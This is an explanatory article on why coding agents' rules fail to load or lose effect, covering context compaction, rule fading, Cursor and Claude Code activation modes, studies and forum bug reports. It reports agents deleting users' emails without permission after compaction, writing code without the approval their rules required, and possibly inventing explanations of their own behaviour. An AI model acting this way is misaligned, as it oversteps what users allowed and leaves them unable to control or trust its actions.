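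Restating a rule after compaction doesn't always make the agent follow it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, and deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the user's next message repeated the restriction, it still did so in 13. The summary may be part of the reason. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the repeated restriction would have contradicted it.

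Summaries can also add rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) is about policies that appear in an agent's own summary without basis in the earlier conversation. A developer checking a saved summary should therefore look for invented restrictions as well as missing ones.

### Why a summary can't keep everything

A harness writes the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need from it. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, model this as a communication problem between two parties. The first sees the whole conversation and sends one message of limited length. The second receives a question that the first never saw and must answer it using only the message. They prove that the shortest summary that lets an agent answer a given set of questions, within a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that solves this problem.

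A summary's length limits how many decisions it can preserve. Suppose a conversation settles *k* independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent may edit each of *k* files. There are 2^*k* possible sets of answers, but fewer than 2^*k* different summaries shorter than *k* bits. At least two conversations with different answers must therefore produce the same summary, and an agent working only from that summary will get some question wrong for at least one of them.

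The theorem implies only that a summary too short to answer all the possible questions must lose something, and what it loses depends on the model. A summary of 1,700 tokens can easily include the one-sentence restriction on refunds, but the model may leave it out because the question "May I edit refund.ts?" hasn't come up yet.

When an agent compacts its context repeatedly, it builds each summary from the previous one. A later summary can't reliably restore what an earlier one omitted without new input, such as a reread file or a reminder from the user. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors accumulate. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

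### Deleted text and text that loses its effect

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context, as in McMillan's sessions. Gamage (2026) tested this without compaction in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Agents from 12 models read a file with eight formatting rules near the start of a debugging session. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report.

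The main result concerns one prohibition in one model. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the incident number. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation continues but keep following requirements.

The figures for each rule support a narrower claim because the results varied by model. At turn 25, Mistral still avoided headings in 87% of reports, the first person in 97% and the word "however" in all of them. Qwen 3.5 added a required closing phrase in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 followed nearly all the rules throughout. Gamage had separate figures for each rule from only four models, so the type of rule may matter less than how strongly a model tends towards the forbidden habit.

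Gamage attributes the decline to weaker attention to the rules as the context grows, but acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, since the models' providers don't expose attention weights. Another possibility is that the agent imitates its own earlier responses. Once it has used bullet points, it has examples of them to copy, and responses that include a required incident number likewise provide examples of including one.

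Deletion and fading need different remedies. If the rule is missing from the context after compaction, the harness has to put it back. If the rule is still there but the agent ignores it, adding a second copy may help by placing the text closer to the current work. Gamage recommends such reminders, but none of the experiment's three setups included them. A hook works in both cases if code can detect the violation.

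Fading can also begin long before compaction. Gamage observed it in sessions that reached at most about 35,000 tokens, so a million-token window that never fills up protects a rule from deletion but not from fading.

### What this means for each activation mode

No study compares the four modes before and after compaction. Most of the evidence is about instructions that appeared once in the conversation, and how well it applies to the four modes depends on how the harness stores and restores each kind of text.

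| Instruction | Closest evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-only | Typed instructions in SWE-chat; Chen's user instructions | High risk, especially for prohibitions |
| File-triggered | Chen's memory entries and tool outputs | Assume the text is gone until a matching file loads it again |
| Agent-requested | Chen's tool outputs | Similar risk for an opened rule, unless the harness restores it |
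| Manual | Chen's user instructions | Similar risk, with the user as the fallback |
| Always-on | Chen's preserved system messages and pinned policies | Little risk of deletion if the harness keeps or restores the text; fading is still possible |

The evidence is most direct for conversation-only instructions. For file-triggered rules, these experiments cover only the loss of a rule, because none of them lets it reload when the agent opens a matching file. Reloading the rule should make the long-term loss smaller than Chen's figures suggest, but it doesn't help if the agent acts before the trigger fires.

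How much such a gap matters depends on the rule's content. If the cents rule disappears for a while, an agent that opens refund.ts can still see fields that hold whole cents and may copy the pattern. A file-triggered rule against altering a column's type in place is harder to infer from the code, because old migrations don't show what the team forbids. Prohibitions like this are therefore better candidates for always-on loading, or for a hook, than conventions the code already demonstrates.

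## How developers use the modes and where they report failures

The experiments favour always-on loading for short conventions and for prohibitions that aren't evident from the code. It's hard to tell whether developers already work this way, because researchers who study public repositories have mostly classified rules by topic rather than by when they load.

### What repositories show about the modes

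In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) examined 401 open-source repositories with Cursor rules. Most were established projects, with about 7,000 GitHub stars on average. They contained 1,876 .mdc files, an average of 4.7 per repository, and one repository had 56. A language model sorted the rules line by line into five themes: project information, conventions, guidelines, directives about the model's own behaviour, and examples.

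Every .mdc file can include the three fields that determine its mode, so a script could easily count the modes in this collection. Neither the five themes nor the categories in the other studies of rule files cover modes, so nobody appears to have measured how often developers choose each one.

Cursor's older format provides some indirect evidence. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali et al., 2026) collected 12,110 .cursorrules files. These files have no frontmatter, and Cursor was designed to include them in every conversation, so they are always-on. The median file was 3.26 KB, or about 800 tokens at four characters per token, and three quarters were under 6 KB. For most of these projects, the whole file would take up less than 1% of a 200,000-token window, so token cost is a weak reason for them to use conditional modes.

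Larger projects may differ from the repositories in this collection, which had a median of 29 commits and of which 68.5% had a single maintainer. Sun and colleagues also read 14 newer .mdc files and added a category for descriptions and scopes, but that sample is far too small to estimate how common each mode is.

Cai et al. report that Galster et al. compared eight ways of configuring coding agents and found that context files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md were the most common. Many repositories used nothing else. Skills and subagents each appeared in fewer than 20% of repositories. Most tools load a root context file in every session, so always-on is probably the most common mode, although a context file in a subdirectory can be file-triggered.

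Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@Skills*, found 56,804 published skills in July 2026. These skills came from only 1,133 GitHub repositories, an average of about 50 each, so many belong to collections made for sharing. The total therefore gives little indication of how many projects use skills in their daily work.

### Why developers change their rules

Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 developers who had configured rules, and 77 of them (77.78%) said they change rules mainly to correct the AI's errors. They usually add a new prohibition rather than edit an existing rule.

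Among 1,540 rule changes in the projects' histories, however, the most common reasons were to cover new context (29.17%) and to add detail (26.59%). This finding and the earlier one may partly describe the same events. If a developer adds "never store money as decimals" after a faulty refund, the commit adds a rule, but its message may not mention the refund.

The survey answers and commits don't show whether an existing rule was in the context when the agent made the mistake. If the cents rule never loaded because its pattern was too narrow, a second prohibition in the same file won't load either. Developers should check whether the existing rule loaded before they write more text.

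Cai and colleagues also found that developers rate architectural constraints as highly important, but their files consist mostly of workflow and formatting instructions. This could affect the choice of mode, because a formatting rule for TypeScript has an obvious file pattern, while a rule about which parts of a program may depend on each other often applies across many folders.

Sun and colleagues found that 67.3% of .cursorrules files never changed after creation. In the more established projects that Jiang and Nam studied, however, developers had modified about three quarters of the rule folders. An unrevised rule can still be useful, but its file pattern may stop matching when the team moves its code.

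### What a complaint can establish

User complaints show failures that prepared experiments might not include. Cursor's staff try to determine whether the rule didn't load, which is a bug, or the model didn't follow a rule that had loaded. In *Auto mode doesn't pay attention to rules*, a forum thread about version 2.6.22 (March 2026), a staff member suggested checking the Active Rules tooltip before sending a request. If the rule isn't listed there, it hasn't loaded. The user can also send Cursor a request ID, which lets staff inspect the prompt the model received.

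Anthropic recommends a similar check in Claude Code. If `/context` lists a file but the model doesn't follow one of its instructions, the wording is probably the problem, according to *debug your config*. The instruction may be vague, conflict with another file or be in a file that has grown too long.

Many users instead ask the agent which rules it received or why it broke one. The answers can be clues, and Cursor's staff have confirmed some of them. But the model can also invent a plausible explanation, so these answers are weaker evidence than a record of the prompt.

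Even a careful test of whether an agent follows its rules can mislead. The blog post *Cursor Agent Mode Ignores .cursorrules* originally reported that the agent followed .cursorrules in none of nine attempts. Cursor's support staff prompted a retest, which showed that both .cursorrules and .mdc files load, and that .mdc files take precedence in a conflict. The original test project contained .mdc files. In a project without them, .cursorrules worked normally, and the post was corrected.

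Complaints can't provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without a problem. Users whose rules work have little reason to post, and a single user may start two threads about the same problem. Counting threads also wouldn't show which mode is least reliable. Users know that an always-on rule should be in every session, so they can easily tell when it is missing, but they may never notice that the model skipped an agent-requested rule.

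### Always-on rules that were missing or ignored

The clearest failures of always-on rules occurred in Cursor in April 2026. In *`alwaysApply: true` rules are being completely ignored now*, a user of version 3.1.17 reported that the agent had begun writing long recaps again, despite a rule telling it to finish with a short confirmation such as "Done." When the user asked why, the agent answered that the rule was in a list of rules it could request, and that it hadn't opened the rule.

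Cursor was treating a rule as agent-requested even though its frontmatter still contained `alwaysApply: true`. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem and called it "a genuine bug". Version 3.2 fixed it for the user who reported it.

The agent's code also complied with another always-on rule, apparently because the agent had copied the surrounding code, which already complied. The same user had at first thought the agent was still following that rule.

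Plugin rules had a related problem. In *`alwaysApply` silently ignored in Rules from Team Plugins*, pchalacis reported that Cursor 3.0.16 treated an always-on plugin rule as agent-requested, and Cursor confirmed the bug. A user of version 3.6.31 later found that some plugin rules and their descriptions were missing from the context entirely. Staff reproduced that too and reopened the ticket.

Another report about version 3.0.16 has no confirmed explanation. In *alwaysApply: true rules AND .cursorrules both silently treated as "requestable"*, a user found that Cursor had listed six always-on rules and the .cursorrules file as requestable. A staff member suspected that Chinese characters in the project's path were the cause, and also suggested removing the `globs` line from the rules. According to Cursor's documentation, `globs` has no effect when `alwaysApply` is true, but the staff member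 said removing it had fixed the problem in a few cases.

| Cursor version | Reported problem | Response from Cursor | Was the text in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3.41 (January 2026) | The agent stopped asking for approval before writing code | A full context makes the model "forget" | Unclear |
| 2.6.22 (March 2026) | The agent added comments despite a rule against them | Asked the user to check whether the rule had loaded | Unknown |
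| 3.0.16 (April 2026) | Six always-on rules became requestable | Suspected the project's path or the `globs` line | No, according to the agent |
| 3.1.17 (April 2026) | Always-on rules became requestable | Reproduced the bug and fixed it in 3.2 | No |
| 3.6.31 (undated) | Some plugin rules were missing | Reproduced the bug and reopened the ticket | No |

In *Cursorrules getting ignored*, the report about version 2.3.41, the user's .cursorrules file told the agent to explain each change and wait for approval. The agent did so for a while, then began writing code without asking. A staff member explained that added files can overflow the context, but didn't establish whether this had removed the rule's text. The agent may have stopped following a rule that was still in the context, as happened in Gamage's experiment.

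In a much older report, *Always Rules Intermittently Fail in Long Sessions in Cursor 49.6*, a user asked for a fixed header in every response and found it missing in 18 of 20 steps. The cause is unclear because the sample rule's frontmatter contained `type: Always`, and `type` isn't one of the three fields that Cursor documents. The user may have written it as shorthand for the menu option, or Cursor may never have treated the rule as always-on.

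Some coding agents introduce always-on rules with wording that weakens them. A user of Cursor 3.0.13 found, from the agent's account of its context, that their rules came with an instruction to follow them "if appropriate". In the thread, *CRITICAL: "Rules" do not survive context compression events*, staff acknowledged that the way version 3.0 presented rules needed improvement. Claude Code similarly tells the model that CLAUDE.md "may or may not be relevant", according to nahas in *Your CLAUDE.md Instructions Are Being Ignored*, which cites issue #22309 on Claude Code's public tracker.

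Such wording may suit a long file of unrelated advice, but it's a poor fit for a rule the developer wants followed every time. Neither report compares it with firmer wording, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### File-triggered rules that didn't load

In *"Apply to specific files" Rules do not appear to be applied?*, a Cursor 2.5.17 user reported that always-on and agent-requested rules worked, but rules with file patterns never seemed to load. One pattern was `**/*.cs`, which should match every C# file. The only reply shown is an automated request for more details, so the cause is unknown.

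The result of the user's test has several possible explanations. The user asked the agent which rules were available "for this file" and told it not to search the code. If the file wasn't already in the context, no pattern would have matched yet. All four sample rules also had both a pattern and a description, and Cursor's documentation doesn't make clear how that combination works. A better test would attach a matching file, use a rule with only a pattern, and have staff look up the request.

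An older version of Cursor may have loaded file-triggered rules only when the user attached or mentioned a matching file in the chat. One user reported this in early 2025 in the discussion under *A Deep Dive into Cursor Rules (> 0.45)*, where the rule didn't load when the agent found and edited such a file by itself. This is a single report, but it fits the prompt text quoted in the same thread, which mentioned files that "the user links".

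Other rules fail because they are in the wrong folder. In *I am not clear on how exactly cursor rules are applied*, Luv_Agarwal reports putting an always-on rule in frontend/.cursor/rules and expecting it to apply to work in frontend. The agent read several files there without receiving the rule. Someone replied that Cursor looks for .cursor/rules only at the workspace root, and suggested either moving the rule there and giving it a pattern or using an AGENTS.md file in the frontend folder.

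Luv_Agarwal also reported that file-triggered and agent-requested rules in the root folder "mostly don't trigger", even with patterns the editor accepted. The reply didn't address this, so the cause is unknown.

In *Cursor rules types and application folders*, another user did see rules from nested folders in Cursor's settings, but the rules' patterns didn't seem to account for the folder's location. Cursor may have changed how it handles nested folders between the two reports. Developers can avoid the uncertainty by keeping rules in the root folder and writing patterns relative to it.

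The unofficial Claude Code Guide warns that Claude Code silently ignores `paths` when a developer writes the patterns as a list, and recommends a single comma-separated string instead. It cites issues #13905 and #17204. Anthropic's documentation uses a list, so the warning probably describes an older version.

It's also unclear what "ignores" means in that warning. If Claude Code discards only the patterns, the rule becomes always-on and uses extra tokens. If it discards the whole rule, the model never receives it. The InstructionsLoaded hook can show which happens in a given version.

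A rule that loads too late, which can happen when an agent creates a new file, is harder to recognize from a complaint. The log would show that the rule loaded, so a developer would naturally conclude that the model had ignored it. They would have to compare the load time with the edit time to find the real cause.

### Agent-requested rules that the model never opened

One of the most detailed reports on this mode is *Apply Intelligently rules, do not seem to apply intelligently*, about Cursor 1.5.9 (August 2025). The user had written many rules for planning, running tests, using the terminal and creating tickets in Linear, a project-management tool. After several tasks that should have called for them, the agent listed only always-on and file-triggered rules as used. Adding likely search terms to the descriptions didn't help.

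These rules were hard to assign to any other conditional mode. Cursor's file-triggered mode couldn't replace the model's judgment because a file pattern can match a C# file but not a request to plan next month's work.

A staff member confirmed that the model can fail to choose a relevant rule. Another possible cause they mentioned was that the model can follow each instruction less exactly when it has many. If the agent's lists were accurate, the rules' full text was absent. Cursor offered no fix and recommended short always-on rules or better descriptions.

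Claude Code users have described the same problem with skills. In *claude code skills dont auto activate*, Scott Spence describes a research skill whose description included the words "research" and "study". When he asked Claude Code to research something, it fetched some documents and answered without opening the skill. It could list the skill when asked, so the skill's description was in the context but its body wasn't. Spence cites issue #9716, in which several users reported similar behaviour.

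mcp.directory's *Why Your Claude Skill Won't Activate (2026)* reports that the maintainers of Anthropic's issue tracker closed another such complaint, #12679, as a duplicate. This suggests they already knew of the problem, but it doesn't show what caused it or whether it was fixed.

Skills can also fail to trigger because the model never sees their descriptions. *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), a blog post about version 2.0.70 of Claude Code, explains that the list of skills and commands had a default limit of 15,000 characters. When the descriptions exceeded it, Claude Code left some out. The system prompt also told the model not to use skills that weren't in the list, so it couldn't choose the missing ones.

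Rewriting the skill's description won't help if the skill is still missing from the agent's list, and a longer description could push out another skill. The first step should be to check the list, preferably with the tool's own commands rather than by asking the agent.

### Manual rules that users forgot

Users have less reason to report a failure when they forgot to invoke a manual rule, because the product worked as configured. So these failures are probably more common than they appear on the forum.

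The user of Cursor 1.5.9 described rules for turning a plan into Linear tickets that were set as agent-requested but had to be treated as manual. The rules worked when the user named them, but if the user forgot, their text was absent from the session and the model shortened the detailed plan to a handful of brief tickets.

Manual instructions can also appear when the user doesn't want them. In *`disable-model-invocation: true` ignored in `.agents/skills/`*, a Cursor user reported that this setting worked for skills in two of Cursor's own folders but had no effect on those in `.agents/skills`, which the model could still see and choose.

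### Rules that seemed to disappear after compaction

In the thread about Cursor 3.0.13 (April 2026), the user reported that the agent broke its rules after compaction in sessions longer than 200,000 tokens. A staff member replied that compaction doesn't remove rules, because Cursor keeps them in parts of the context that it doesn't summarize. They added that the model may still follow the rules less well after a summary replaces the conversation, and that Cursor knew about this problem.

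The user later questioned whether compaction was the cause. The failures had begun after an upgrade from version 2.3.41, and the staff member confirmed that version 3.0 had changed how Cursor passes rules to the model. Either the upgrade or the long sessions could explain the failures. In *I just upgraded 2.3 to 3.0*, a thread by the same user, staff asked whether the agent broke the rules from the start of a new chat or only after compaction, and the answer could have distinguished the two explanations.

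The thread about version 3.1.17 includes a more likely case of lost text. While Cursor was working on the bug, staff advised users to add each missing rule to the conversation by typing @ and its name. One user did this and found that the rules disappeared when Cursor summarized the conversation. A staff member later said that always-on rules, when they work correctly, survive summarization because Cursor places them near the system prompt.

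These two accounts are compatible because naming the rule put its text into the conversation, where a summary could replace it. The workaround made the rule manual in practice, and the user had to name it again after each compaction.

For Claude Code's path-scoped rules, Anthropic documents the loss as expected behaviour, so users shouldn't expect a fix.

### Workarounds and what they cost

Moving text to an always-on file is the most direct workaround for a rule that doesn't load, and Cursor's staff recommend it for short, precise rules. The user of Cursor 1.5.9 did this with long rules. With about 20 always-on rules, the context was regularly at least 60% full. After the user switched many of them back, leaving 7 to 9 attached by default, context usage fell to 23–27%.

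If the window held 200,000 tokens and the rest of the context was similar, those dozen extra rules averaged nearly 6,000 tokens each. Short rules would have used far fewer tokens, so it may be worth making only the essential lines always-on.

Yin and colleagues write that teams often skip skills and paste their workflows into AGENTS.md, because that file always loads and needs no setup. They don't count how many teams do this, and they are promoting an alternative. Their @skills protocol lets a user load any skill by typing its path, without keeping a description of the skill in the context. This manual mode doesn't rely on the model to choose a skill, but the user has to remember it.

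Developers who want to keep a rule agent-requested can put trigger phrases in its description. One user in the discussion of Cursor 0.45 recommended starting the description with "USE WHEN", as in "USE WHEN writing or modifying tests". The user also advised against giving a rule both a description and a file pattern, since the extra description would take the model's attention away from the others.

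Some skill authors word their descriptions as commands. mcp.directory describes an experiment in which a description beginning with "ALWAYS invoke this skill when" led the model to open the skill every time in tests without hooks. An ordinary description did so 37% of the time in tests with hooks. Because the hook setup also differed, these two figures don't isolate the effect of the wording.

Longer descriptions also add tokens to every request. Yin and colleagues estimate that descriptions full of trigger conditions use about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones. They cite a Stripe skill with roughly 150 words of these conditions. At six characters per word, about 16 such descriptions would have filled the skill list in Claude Code 2.0.70. An author who lengthens a description to make one skill easier to choose could therefore push another off the list.

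If every author writes "ALWAYS", the word also stops helping the model choose between skills, whereas a description of the situation is still informative.

The usual advice for rules that load but lose their effect is to remind the agent of them. In *Cursor is ignoring even the most simple rules in iteration development approach*, a reply recommended repeating a critical rule after three or four turns. Other replies from Cursor's staff suggested restating the important rules after compaction, or naming the violated rule and asking the agent to redo the work.

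Repeating a rule uses few tokens, but the user has to watch the session and remember what to repeat. The next summary may also omit the reminder, although in Claude Code a SessionStart hook can restore the text.

Cursor's staff also recommend shorter sessions and a new chat for each task. This avoids compaction and loads the rules afresh, but the new session lacks what the developer and the agent worked out in the old one. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025), a blog post, recommends moving important information from the conversation to files. Doing this before starting a new chat reduces the loss. The post also suggests checking changes from long sessions for conventions that the agent followed at first and later dropped.

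Rewording a prohibition as a positive instruction may also help. Cursor's staff have said that models usually follow negative rules less well, but Cai and colleagues found that developers typically respond to errors by adding such rules. One forum reply suggested replacing "NEVER use the go command" with an instruction to use a specific path for all Go commands, which gives the agent an alternative to the forbidden action. Some prohibitions, such as "Leave the refund code alone", have no such alternative, so a permission rule that blocks the edit is better than new wording.
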